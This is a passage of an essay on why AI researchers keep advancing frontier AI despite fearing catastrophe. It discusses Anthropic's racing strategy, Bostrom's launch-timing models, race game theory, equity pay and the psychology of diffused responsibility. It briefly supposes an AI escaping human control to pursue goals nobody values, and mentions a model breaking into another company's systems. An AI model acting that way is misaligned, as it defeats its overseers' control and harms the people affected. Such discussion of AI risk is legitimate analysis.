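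Anthropic seems to have understood this problem at first. Carlsmith says there is some evidence that early investors believed the company had committed to not pushing the frontier forward. He thinks it did make sacrifices to hold back, and he distinguishes abandoning a sincere intention from breaking a promise. Either way, the company stopped holding back. One would expect this if influence comes from leading, because a company that stays behind to avoid speeding up the race gives up the influence it entered to gain.

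On November 18, 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, joined scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders in signing the MisAnthropic Statement. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes the statement as saying that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". This description is hard to dispute, but Anthropic would reply that the race is the reason for its strategy. The critics need to show that the race would be slower or safer without the company, but nobody can observe how the years since 2021 would have gone without it.

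Some evidence also favors Anthropic. The Greek-language Reuters Breakingviews column *Η Anthropic μπορεί να βοηθήσει καλύτερα την ανθρωπότητα* (2026) credits the company with delaying its Mythos model over fears of cyberattacks and with paying for research into what goes on inside its models. It adds that Amodei has called for rules that would slow the whole industry. A company that only wanted to win would be less likely to ask for such rules.

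### Everyone thinks they are the careful one

The writer Jasmine Sun, quoted in The Week, says Amodei believes survival depends on Anthropic building superintelligence before "less responsible" competitors such as OpenAI and the Chinese government. An OpenAI researcher can think the same about Meta, and a Chinese researcher about the Americans. These researchers can't all be right that their own developer is the most careful, but the belief can lead each of them to speed up the race.

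Suppose that two companies are equally careful, but each one's staff think the other would be twice as dangerous. Moving the lead from one to the other doesn't improve safety, because *R* and *C* are the same and the formula's gain is zero. The race is still faster, so everyone is worse off even though both staffs estimated the danger honestly. People also tend to think well of the place where they work, and Carlsmith admits that a company can become an echo chamber that changes its employees' views.

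One response is that people should follow the rule they would want everyone in their position to follow, which here would mean staying out. Carlsmith answers that some developers intend to press ahead whatever anyone else does, so cautious people staying out would not stop them. This is a good answer when rivals are reckless, but a weak one when a rival's staff are reasoning the same way, because each side is then using the other as its reason to continue.

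### Trusting the people in charge

A researcher who joins the careful company is also betting that it will stay careful when that becomes expensive. Anthropic has tried to make this more likely. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, and a trust devoted to that purpose appoints four of the seven directors. The founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares. Reuters Breakingviews considers the founders' commitment sincere but points out that it is still largely up to them to decide what is good for humanity, and that they can make mistakes.

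Sincerity may make the problem worse. A former employee told The Washington Post that many staff think it is "responsible" for the company "to acquire more power" because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. People who think this way can see almost any commercial success as progress for safety.

Critics also point to the company's conduct. The Next Web notes that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a safety policy commitment that had applied regardless of what its competitors did. Soares, posting as So8res, describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei turned to Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. The episode is small, but a company whose strategy depends on sounding the alarm needs a chief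 executive who answers that question directly. By late November, Nolan (2026) was reporting in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the newly public company was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped create it.

Anthropic set itself a stricter test in a 2023 essay, saying it should always act as though safety might prove impossible, or nearly so, unless it had enough evidence to rule that out. Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan to align superintelligence, so it is hard to believe the company has that evidence. Anthropic has raised the alarm, through Amodei's call for a slower pace and its staff's warnings, but it has also kept building.

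Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race and do safety research for everyone's use. He wishes he were more confident that it would. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he was comfortable taking shares in the company when his own work might show that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith had written that he would arrange his finances so he could afford to leave or see the shares lose value, though he recognized that some risk of distorted judgment would remain.

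### The case from benefits

Some people think that superintelligence is worth a large risk even if there is no race. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Coxon read at school, makes a version of this case in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases, reverse aging and help prevent wars and pandemics.

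His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching lengthens expected life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how much life there is to gain. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, it would be 33%.

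The more useful question is how long to wait while safety research brings the risk down. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Before that point, another year of waiting prevents more expected deaths than it costs. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5%, which matches 40 years of remaining life. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the model favors launching once the chance of killing everyone is down to about 19%.

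Carlsmith, who discusses the paper in his essay on restraint, thinks the 2.5% is too high. Only about 0.75% of people die in a given year. The figures differ because people age, so that their chance of dying rises later. For a delay of a few years, the lower figure is the better guide to how many people would die waiting. Putting it into Bostrom's formula changes the results a great deal:

| Risk if launched today | Best wait at Bostrom's death rate | Best wait at Carlsmith's death rate |
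|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | about 5 years |
| 20% | about 8 months | about 11 years |
| 50% | about 9 years | about 20 years |

The longest waits in the last column are too long, because people would age in the meantime. But for someone who puts the risk at 10%, the choice of death rate determines whether to launch at once or wait for years.

Bostrom's fuller models allow for people who care less about the distant future or who dislike gambling with their lives. They also allow for safety research speeding up once the dangerous system exists and can be studied directly. In many of these models, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This would justify pretraining work like Coxon's if someone could then make the pause happen, which may not be possible in a close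 race.

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he counts only the interests of people alive today. A reply to critics under the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, apparently by Bostrom, says that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. Leaving out future generations makes a large difference, because extinction would also prevent every later life. Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) considered humanity as a whole and found that risks of a few percent could be rational to take, and that selfish actors should accept more. A few percent is far below 97%, and also well below Hubinger's and Carlsmith's estimates.

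In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that nobody has asked the people who would be taking the gamble. He suspects that most of them would think anyone who offered it had lost their mind. He wants consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. Bostrom's own comparison to surgery supports the objection, since a surgeon needs the patient's consent even for an operation the surgeon thinks is in the patient's interest.

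### Those who would welcome successors

A small minority would not regard the end of human control as a disaster. Häggström mentions "AI successionists", who favor AI replacing the human race. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that AI would eventually succeed humans and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. Researchers who hold this view can work on capabilities without conflict, because they could accept the outcome that others dread.

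This is different from caring about the welfare of AI systems. Anthropic says that Claude may have moral status and that it wants to treat Claude well, but it also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct or stop it.

Even a successionist has reason to worry about building superintelligence before anyone understands it. A system that escaped control might have no experiences and pursue something that neither people nor any successor worth having would value. Anyone who believes the replacement would be an improvement must believe that its makers can shape what it cares about, which Hubinger and Marks say nobody can yet do. Hubinger, Marks and Coxon all treat extinction as a catastrophe to prevent.

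## The view that competition, pay and shared responsibility keep people in place

On February 2, 2026, David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a committee of Canada's House of Commons why he thinks companies keep building superintelligence. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he first cited the thought that "If we don't do it, somebody else will" and "the desire to make tons of money". He then said that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity, an attitude he called "incredibly antisocial". Krueger (2026) also said that the companies have so much more talent than governments partly because they can pay "much higher salaries".

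Krueger has feared extinction from AI since 2012 and initiated the one-sentence statement of 2023 that Altman and Amodei signed. He is also a campaigner. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which supports a ban on superintelligence, lists him as chief executive of the nonprofit Evitable. He gave the committee no data on anyone's motives, but his account is fairly sympathetic to the AI companies' chief executives. He thinks they are scared of what they are building and want the race defused, but generally don't believe that anything can do it. He thinks governments could stop the race by controlling advanced chips.

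This explanation could apply even to researchers who have no good argument for their work, including those who think Anthropic's bet is a bad one. Competition limits what a company can do, while pay and shared responsibility affect the people inside it.

### Two games that look alike

Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's. Higher is better. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma:

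| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A gets one more point by racing either way, so it races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed.

The second table is an assurance game:

| | B slows | B races |
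|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by copying B. If *p* is the chance that B slows, A's expected payoff is 1 + 3*p* from slowing and 2 + *p* from racing, so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. Neither company wants to race if it is sure the other will slow, but both can still end up racing if each expects the other to.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the AI race as "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because a company that slows alone risks defeat, but slowing alone is also the worst result in an assurance game. The two games differ in whether a company would still race if it knew that its rivals had slowed. Public appeals don't reveal which game the companies are in. Altman told reporters in July that pacing development is "in everyone's interest", and the head of a company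 could honestly say so in either game, since each company gains when its rival slows.

The answer depends largely on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose a company that races alone gets 5 if it keeps control of what it builds and nothing if it doesn't, and keep the other payoffs from the first table. With a chance *q* of losing control, racing against a rival that has slowed pays only if

(1 − *q*) × 5 > 3

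which means that *q* must be below 40%. At 10%, the company is in a prisoner's dilemma. At 50%, racing alone is worth 2.5, and the company would rather slow if its rival does. So the people who most fear losing control have the least reason to call the race a prisoner's dilemma. If they thought that any superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, they would gain nothing by racing even against a rival that raced.

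But companies estimate *q* differently, and a single optimist can lead them all to race. A company that puts the risk at 10% will race whatever its rivals do. A more worried rival knows this and races too, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. More competitors also make trust harder. In the assurance game, if a company has four rivals, thinks each is 80% likely to slow, and believes that one racer would ruin the arrangement, it puts the chance that all four slow at 0.8⁴, or about 41%, which is too low to justify slowing.

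The remedies differ too. Companies or countries in an assurance game need good evidence of what the others are doing, while those in a prisoner's dilemma also need someone to make racing less attractive. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe developers who worry about catastrophe as "stuck in a collective action problem" and propose a treaty that addresses both needs. Inspectors would monitor AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored site. Countries that broke the rules could face sanctions. They estimate that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

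Anthropic's account of its position resembles the bottom right-hand corner of either table. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi, reads the prospectus as ruling out pacing development unilaterally. He also says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. That may be true, and such competition helps explain why the job exists. It explains less well why a frightened person takes the job, because an engineer who resigns doesn't lose the race and can earn a good living elsewhere.

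### What the jobs pay

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). That was about six times what Google paid before its stock-market listing, after adjusting for inflation. It also equaled 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with an average of about 6% for the 18 technology companies in The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. Many salaries start above $200,000. In August 2025, OpenAI also gave research and engineering staff one-time bonuses, some of which reached several million dollars, according to Calcalist.

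At Anthropic the sums are larger because its share price rose so fast. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* cites a CNBC calculation that employees' combined stake was worth about $232 billion at the listing price of $83, an average of roughly $44 million each. Few employees hold close to that average. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 5,100 of the 5,300 employees hold more than $1 million in equity and about 600 hold more than $100 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees have $1 million or more in equity they have already earned. According to VCCircle's *Anthropic's record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, both estimates come from models, because the company doesn't disclose what individual employees hold.

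Employees earn these shares over time, a process called vesting. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* describes the usual arrangement in the technology industry, in which a new employee gets nothing for the first year, a quarter of the award at 12 months and the rest gradually over the next three years. Anyone who leaves keeps what has vested and loses the rest. Anthropic's finance chief received options on these terms in 2024, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units, which are promises of shares, also take four years to earn. Until November 2026 they had a second condition, that they could not vest before the listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

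The first wait seems to be getting shorter. Coxon needed six months at Anthropic rather than a year. OpenAI has scrapped its own six-month wait, according to *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*, Particle.news' summary of the Journal's reporting. So someone who quit OpenAI as early as Coxon quit Anthropic might leave with some shares.

### How a grant becomes a reason to stay

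An ordinary share award can become very hard to give up if the share price rises while the award vests. According to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, investors paid $5.61 per Anthropic share in March 2025, $14.10 that September, $25.91 in February 2026 and $58.90 in May.

Suppose an engineer joined Anthropic in March 2025 with $1 million in shares at the investors' price, or about 178,000 shares, vesting evenly over four years with nothing vesting until the end of the first year. When Anthropic listed 20 months later, the engineer would have lost about 104,000 unvested shares by resigning, worth $8.6 million at $83 each. One month's vesting was worth about $21,000 when the engineer joined and about $308,000 at the listing. An engineer in that position could feel trapped even if nobody at Anthropic made any threats.

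The real figures are on the same scale. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that someone who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now have about $66 million of stock once it vests. The company's option holders had $119 billion in paper gains at the end of September, of which $73 billion had vested. Most of the other $46 billion depends on people staying at the company.

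Share sales can also encourage employees to stay. Until a private company allows them, employees can't be sure their stock will ever be worth anything. A sale shows that they can turn shares into cash, and its rules can reward long service. Anthropic's 2025 buyback was open only to people with at least two years at the company, who could sell up to 20% of their shares for at most $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The next sale, in April 2026, covered $4.66 billion of stock at $25.91 a share, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports. Anyone who sold then got less than a third of the November price and would have made more by waiting.

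But selling shares can also make it easier to leave, because someone who has sold enough to live on for life can resign on principle without needing another salary. OpenAI's staff sold $1.5 billion of shares in 2024 and $6.6 billion in October 2025, and Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* reports a further buyback of about $7 billion, open to former employees too. The sales probably make leaving harder for people with a lot still to vest and easier for those who have earned most of their shares.

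The limits on selling shares after Anthropic's listing are a weaker reason to stay than they seem, because employees who resign keep their vested shares. Employees could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that most must then schedule their sales in advance, many with a 60-day wait. Owning the stock has a longer-lasting effect, since staff have much of their wealth in a company whose value depends on fast progress. An employee with $10 million in Anthropic stock who argues for a slowdown is arguing against their own financial interest, and this remains true after they quit unless they sell.

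Even Anthropic employees who don't want the money for themselves have a reason to wait for it, because the company matches shares they give to charity. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, those hired before May 17, 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one they give. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, matched one-to-one. The matching shares for donations made in August 2026 alone cost the company about $2 billion, so employees themselves gave stock worth roughly $700 million to $2 billion. Simple greed doesn't easily explain donations of that size. The match also means that an employee who hopes to do good with the money loses several times as much of it by leaving early.

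IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports that Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said Anthropic had seen very little attrition and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving. He may be right, but he is an outsider who runs a market in such shares, and belief in the company's mission would also explain low turnover. Early employees who are alarmed by AI often have both money and the mission as reasons to stay. Nicholas Joseph, who is responsible for training Anthropic's model, wrote alongside his signature on the July petition that rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society". He also joined early enough to be extremely rich, so neither his staying nor his signature shows which motive matters more.

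Pay is a reason to stay at Anthropic or OpenAI, but a weak reason to stay in pretraining. Safety researchers at these companies also receive stock, as do administrative staff. An employee who is afraid of losing unvested shares can keep them by moving to safety work, as Coxon briefly did, if the company has a safety job to offer.

### What bystanders do

The psychology of shared responsibility begins with *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, a 1968 paper by John Darley and Bibb Latané. They put each participant, a New York University student, alone in a room to discuss the problems of college life with others over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, stammering, choking and asking for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so participants could not find out what the others were doing. Darley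 and Latané varied how many other people each participant believed were listening and timed how long the participant took to leave the room and get help.

The last column in this table, calculated from their results, gives the chance that at least one bystander would have helped before the victim's microphone cut out if everyone present had acted independently at the measured rate.

| Group, including the victim | Participants who helped in time | Average delay | Chance that someone helps |
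|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 3 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 6 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Each person was much less likely to act in a larger group. Darley and Latané attributed this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible when others could also act. The samples were small, with only 13 people tested at the smallest group size and 13 at the largest. Many of those who did nothing were visibly concerned, with trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right.

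The last column barely changes, however. Five reluctant bystanders together give the victim about the same chance of being helped as one willing bystander. Evidence from real streets is even more encouraging. Richard Philpot and colleagues, in *Would I be helped?* (2019), studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, for example by calming an aggressor or pulling him away, and someone was more likely to step in when more people were present. This is consistent with the laboratory result, because a larger crowd can contain more helpers even if each person in it is less likely to help.

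As on a street, somebody among an AI company's thousands of employees does speak up. Coxon did, and more than 1,200 people had signed the July petition when Axios described it. But a single resignation does not stop a training run, whereas a person having a seizure often needs only one helper. If it took 500 of a company's 5,000 staff to change its course, a drop in each person's chance of acting from 85% to 31% would still leave more than enough people. A drop to 5% would leave about 250, and the company would carry on. Diffusion of responsibility may therefore do far more harm in a large company than on a street, even if it affects each person no more strongly.

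In other respects the comparison is poor. Darley and Latané's participants could assume that someone else had already fetched help, whereas people at a frontier company can see that the next model is still being trained. They can, however, assume that someone else is making it safe. DePue's remark about "building the brain" describes the kind of arrangement in which this could happen. The pretraining engineer may rely on the alignment team, who may rely on the people who test the finished model, who may rely on executives not to release it if the tests go badly. Each of them may do careful work while nobody takes responsibility for whether the company should be building the model at all.

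A different experiment by Latané and Darley, also from 1968, may fit AI's earlier history better. They let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. 75% of those who were alone reported it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. People took the others' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong. Krueger told the Canadian committee that extinction was a taboo subject for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. A young researcher who rarely heard the risk discussed could easily have concluded that the experts had good reasons not to worry. Silence is a weaker explanation in 2026, at least at Anthropic, where senior staff give odds of catastrophe on social media.

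### People who cause harm together

Bystander research doesn't quite fit engineers who train models, because they help build the systems. The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how ordinary people bring themselves to do harmful things. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), he argued that people usually follow their moral standards because they would condemn themselves for violating them, but that they can switch off this self-condemnation without changing the standards. They may tell themselves that a harmful act serves a worthy purpose, give it a harmless name, or compare it with something worse. They may also put the responsibility on those in authority, spread it across a group, or avoid looking at the consequences. His list also includes dehumanizing or blaming the victims, which has no obvious counterpart in AI research.

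Bandura thought division of labor was a particularly effective way of spreading responsibility. When a project is split into small jobs that each look harmless, he argued, people concentrate on doing their own job well and stop thinking about the morality of the whole. A 1975 experiment he ran with Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson supports part of this. Students who believed they were setting the strength of electric shocks, though none were delivered, chose stronger ones when the shock would be an average of several people's choices than when each person's choice counted alone.

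Large training projects fit this description fairly well. One engineer cleans text, another keeps thousands of chips running and a third makes the calculations 5% faster. None of these tasks feels dangerous, but they all bring superintelligence nearer, if it is coming. Coxon once assumed that governments would step in if necessary, which is plausibly an example of leaving responsibility to those in authority.

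Bandura's theory can explain too much. "Our competitors would be less careful" might quiet an engineer's conscience, but it is also a premise of Anthropic's bet, which might be correct. An engineer who says it could be giving a reason or an excuse. It would help to know whether the engineer would change jobs if the competitors turned out to be just as careful. Moral disengagement also works mainly by keeping harm out of mind, so it fits badly with someone like Hubinger, whose job is to look for harm. It fits better with Coxon's description of many people at OpenAI.

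No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI engineers feel less responsible for catastrophic risk when they work in larger teams. The closest evidence is *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), for which David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers often thought the questions in ethics guidelines were outside their power or not their job. They built components that other people would combine into products, and tended to see possible harms as the responsibility of people earlier or later in the supply chain. Bandura would predict this attitude, but the interviews were about AI in general, not superintelligence, and they can't show that splitting up the work caused it. Some of the engineers may have been right that they had no control over how others used their components.

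### Those who gave up the money, and those who never had it

Pay doesn't keep everyone in place, as Coxon's departure from Anthropic shows. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticizing the company. He said he expected to lose vested equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later backed down and let him keep it. His case also shows that an employer could put even vested shares at risk.

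These cases show that money doesn't keep everyone from leaving, but not how many people it does keep, because those who stay for the money rarely say so. Anthropic's listing offers a better test. If unvested stock and the wait for cash have been keeping worried people in place, departures should rise after early 2027, when employees can sell another 35% of their holdings, and should rise most among people whose awards have largely vested. If those people stay, pay was probably not what kept them. There is already some evidence that pay isn't what keeps the most senior people. Altman owns no equity in OpenAI and earned $76,001 in 2024, although his other investments have made him a billionaire. It is also difficult to believe that someone with $100 million in vested stock would build a technology they fear to earn another $10 million.

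Academics are an even better test, since many advance the same technology for a small fraction of the pay. Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, published FlashAttention in 2022. It speeds up the central calculation in language models by moving less data in and out of a chip's slower memory, and anyone could use it for free. American doctoral students typically receive stipends in the tens of thousands of dollars a year. They also work in small teams with their names on the results, so they share the responsibility with fewer people. The test is still imperfect, because some of them hope for a well-paid job later and many probably don't fear superintelligence.

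Pay and shared responsibility do less to explain Krueger's own early work. He already feared human extinction from AI when he went to Montreal to study deep learning. In 2016 he was the lead author of a paper on zoneout, a way to improve learning in recurrent neural networks, which were then widely used for language. It was a small contribution to AI's capabilities, and he made it as a graduate student, without stock or a giant project that would spread the responsibility among many people. He was also trying to understand a technology that worried him, a motive he didn't mention when he discussed the companies in his testimony to the committee.

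This view also leaves out curiosity. *The Doomsday Invention*, a 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes him asking Hinton why he kept doing AI research when he expected governments to use the technology to terrorize people. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". By then he was earning money from part-time work at Google, but he had already spent decades studying neural networks in universities when most of his field thought they were a dead end.

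## The view that people hold the belief but do not act on it

Hinton told Bostrom that the prospect of discovery was too sweet, admitting that this kept him at work rather than the usual justifications. Coxon suspected something similar of many people at OpenAI, who he thought had not internalized the stakes. Such researchers can sincerely say that superintelligence may kill everyone and keep training models, with no theory of why that is justified and no great need for the money, because the belief has little effect on what they do.

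Psychologists and philosophers have described several ways a person can hold a belief without acting on it. In each case an observer would see a worried person who keeps working, but the explanations lead to different predictions.

### How engineers live with the danger

In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the cynical answer that an engineer who expects to die either way may as well get rich first. They think this explains some of the behavior but not most of it, and they put more weight on ordinary human failings.

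One explanation is that people get used to risk. Engineers generally design a bridge so that its chance of serious structural failure over fifty years is below 1 in 100,000. A 10% chance of catastrophe is ten thousand times higher, yet AI researchers discuss such figures casually. Anesthesia offers a precedent. By the 1950s it was killing between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients, over a hundred times the present rate, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades. Anesthetists had studied the problem extensively, but their death rate looked good by the standards of medicine, so they probably came to see each death as an unpreventable tragedy.

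Some of the other precedents are weaker. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker who disputed the evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer, died of colon cancer, which long-term smokers get 39% more often than non-smokers. On that figure, the chance that smoking caused his cancer was only about 28%. Fisher also denied the danger, whereas these AI researchers assert it. The bridge comparison is also incomplete. If an engineer refuses to build a dangerous bridge, the public has no bridge and is safe, but a researcher who accepts Anthropic's bet thinks that if they refused to build AI, someone else would build a worse system.

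Yudkowsky and Soares add that first-time builders are usually too optimistic, and that many engineers and executives may not quite believe what they say. What people say in public, what they tell themselves in private and what they actually expect to happen to them can all differ. The main example is Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world and the great companies that would come first. Yudkowsky and Soares say the remark has a "missing mood", a phrase they borrow from the economist Bryan Caplan. They argue that anyone who had taken in the first half would be grieving or horrified, and would not have gone on to the second.

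Mood is a poor guide to belief, though. Altman was probably joking. People who live with a threat for years do not stay visibly frightened, and an executive giving an interview has good reason to look calm. Coxon said some of the same people sounded more afraid in private. Better evidence exists on how far intentions affect behavior, although most of it is not about AI.

### From intention to action

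The intention-behavior gap is psychologists' term for the shortfall between what people intend and what they do. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments that measured it. In each, researchers randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that strengthened an intention, then compared their later behavior with that of a control group. The usual measure of such effects is *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary.

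Intentions rose by *d* = 0.66 and behavior by *d* = 0.36. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group but scored higher on behavior than only about 64%. Strengthening people's intentions therefore does change their behavior, but by considerably less than it changes their intentions. McDermott (2016) contrasts this result with a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau, which found a weaker effect for exercise.

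Ten years after their meta-analysis, Sheeran and Webb reviewed the wider research in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (2016). They estimated that people carry out about half of their intentions. The gap comes mainly from people who mean to change and don't, whom psychologists call "inclined abstainers".

Several things widen the gap between what people intend and what they do. Intentions predict behavior less well when the behavior is a habit. People put off unpleasant tasks, and they miss brief or rare opportunities to act, especially if they could reach the goal in several ways and have not settled on one. They also follow through less often on vague goals than on specific ones. An engineer who resolves to "do something about the risk" could quit, move to safety work, organize colleagues or stay and try to gain influence, but can keep going to work as usual without choosing any of these.

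Speaking up is also socially uncomfortable. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that anyone who talked seriously about extinction in 2015 got the kind of puzzled look "that many humans fear worse than death". Talking about extinction has become less uncomfortable, at least at Anthropic, but telling colleagues that their work is wrong is still harder than agreeing with them that the future looks frightening.

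Sheeran and Webb's review reports that when people intend to do something partly because of the kind of person they want to be, they become less likely to do it if others notice the intention. They seem to feel that they already are that kind of person. An engineer who gives a frightening p(doom) at a party, or signs an open letter, might get some of the same feeling. People are more likely to follow through if they feel morally obliged to act or expect to regret doing nothing.

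The best-tested remedy is an if-then plan, in which a person decides in advance what to do when a particular situation arises. Across 94 studies, people who made such plans did better than people who only had the intention, by *d* = 0.65. An engineer's plan might be, "If one of our models breaks into another company's systems again, I will ask for a transfer that week."

But this research is about people who have already formed an intention. Someone who thinks the danger is real but has never concluded that they personally should leave has no such intention. Marks wrote that many staff desperately want to slow down, but that is a wish about the pace of AI development, which no engineer can change alone. The intention-behavior gap can explain why somebody who has decided to quit is still there a year later, but not why so few people decide to quit.

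### Climate researchers who fly

Climate researchers know more than almost anyone about the danger of climate change, and they add to it by flying to conferences and field sites. Whitmarsh, Capstick and colleagues (2020), in *Use of aviation by climate change researchers*, surveyed academics by email in August 2017, mostly at 30 universities chosen from the top, middle and bottom of a world ranking. They received 1,408 replies, a response rate of 14%, and compared 219 people for whom climate change or sustainability was a major part of the job with about 830 for whom it was no part.

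| | Climate researchers | Other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work flights per year | 2–3 | 2 |
| Do fieldwork | 64.8% | 41.3% |
| Offset the emissions of work flights at least occasionally | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| Chose another form of transport in the past year because of emissions | 37.9% | 16.5% |
| Skipped a work event in the past year because of emissions | 29.2% | 5% |

The paper originally reported about five flights for climate researchers and four for the others, and news reports may still repeat those numbers. A *Corrigendum* (2021) lowered both numbers to the figures in the table but did not change the conclusions.

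The climate researchers were more worried about the effects of flying and felt more responsible for them, but they flew more. Professors of climate science flew most of all. Fieldwork explained only part of the difference. Whitmarsh and colleagues found that being a professor and taking many personal flights were two of the strongest predictors of how much people flew for work. Worry about climate change made no detectable difference. CAST, the climate research center that Whitmarsh directs, quotes her conclusion that "knowledge alone is not enough".

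Climate researchers were nearly six times as likely as other researchers to have skipped an event because of the emissions, but they still flew at least as much. In a second study, of 362 researchers, those who read a short text about aviation and the climate expressed a stronger intention to fly less than those who read about changing a car tire. Whitmarsh and colleagues did not check whether they later flew less, and Webb and Sheeran's results suggest that the effect on flying would have been smaller than the effect on intentions.

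If AI researchers behave like this, we would expect them to sign letters, give money away and move between teams while the training of new models continues. The summer of 2026 roughly fit this pattern. Staff signed the July petition, and Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28.

But the comparison fails in important ways. Flying is only a by-product of climate research, whereas Coxon's job was to build the thing he feared. Someone who works on pretraining is more like a petroleum engineer who is alarmed by climate change, and the climate researchers are more like Hubinger and Marks, who study a danger and add to it indirectly. The harms also differ, because one flight does a small amount of fairly certain damage, while one AI engineer slightly raises the chance of an enormous disaster that may never happen. Climate researchers do not expect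 their own flights to kill them, but AI researchers who expect catastrophe within a decade have reason to fear for themselves and their children. If they fail to act, habit and convenience seem too weak to be the whole explanation.

### Changing the belief to fit the job

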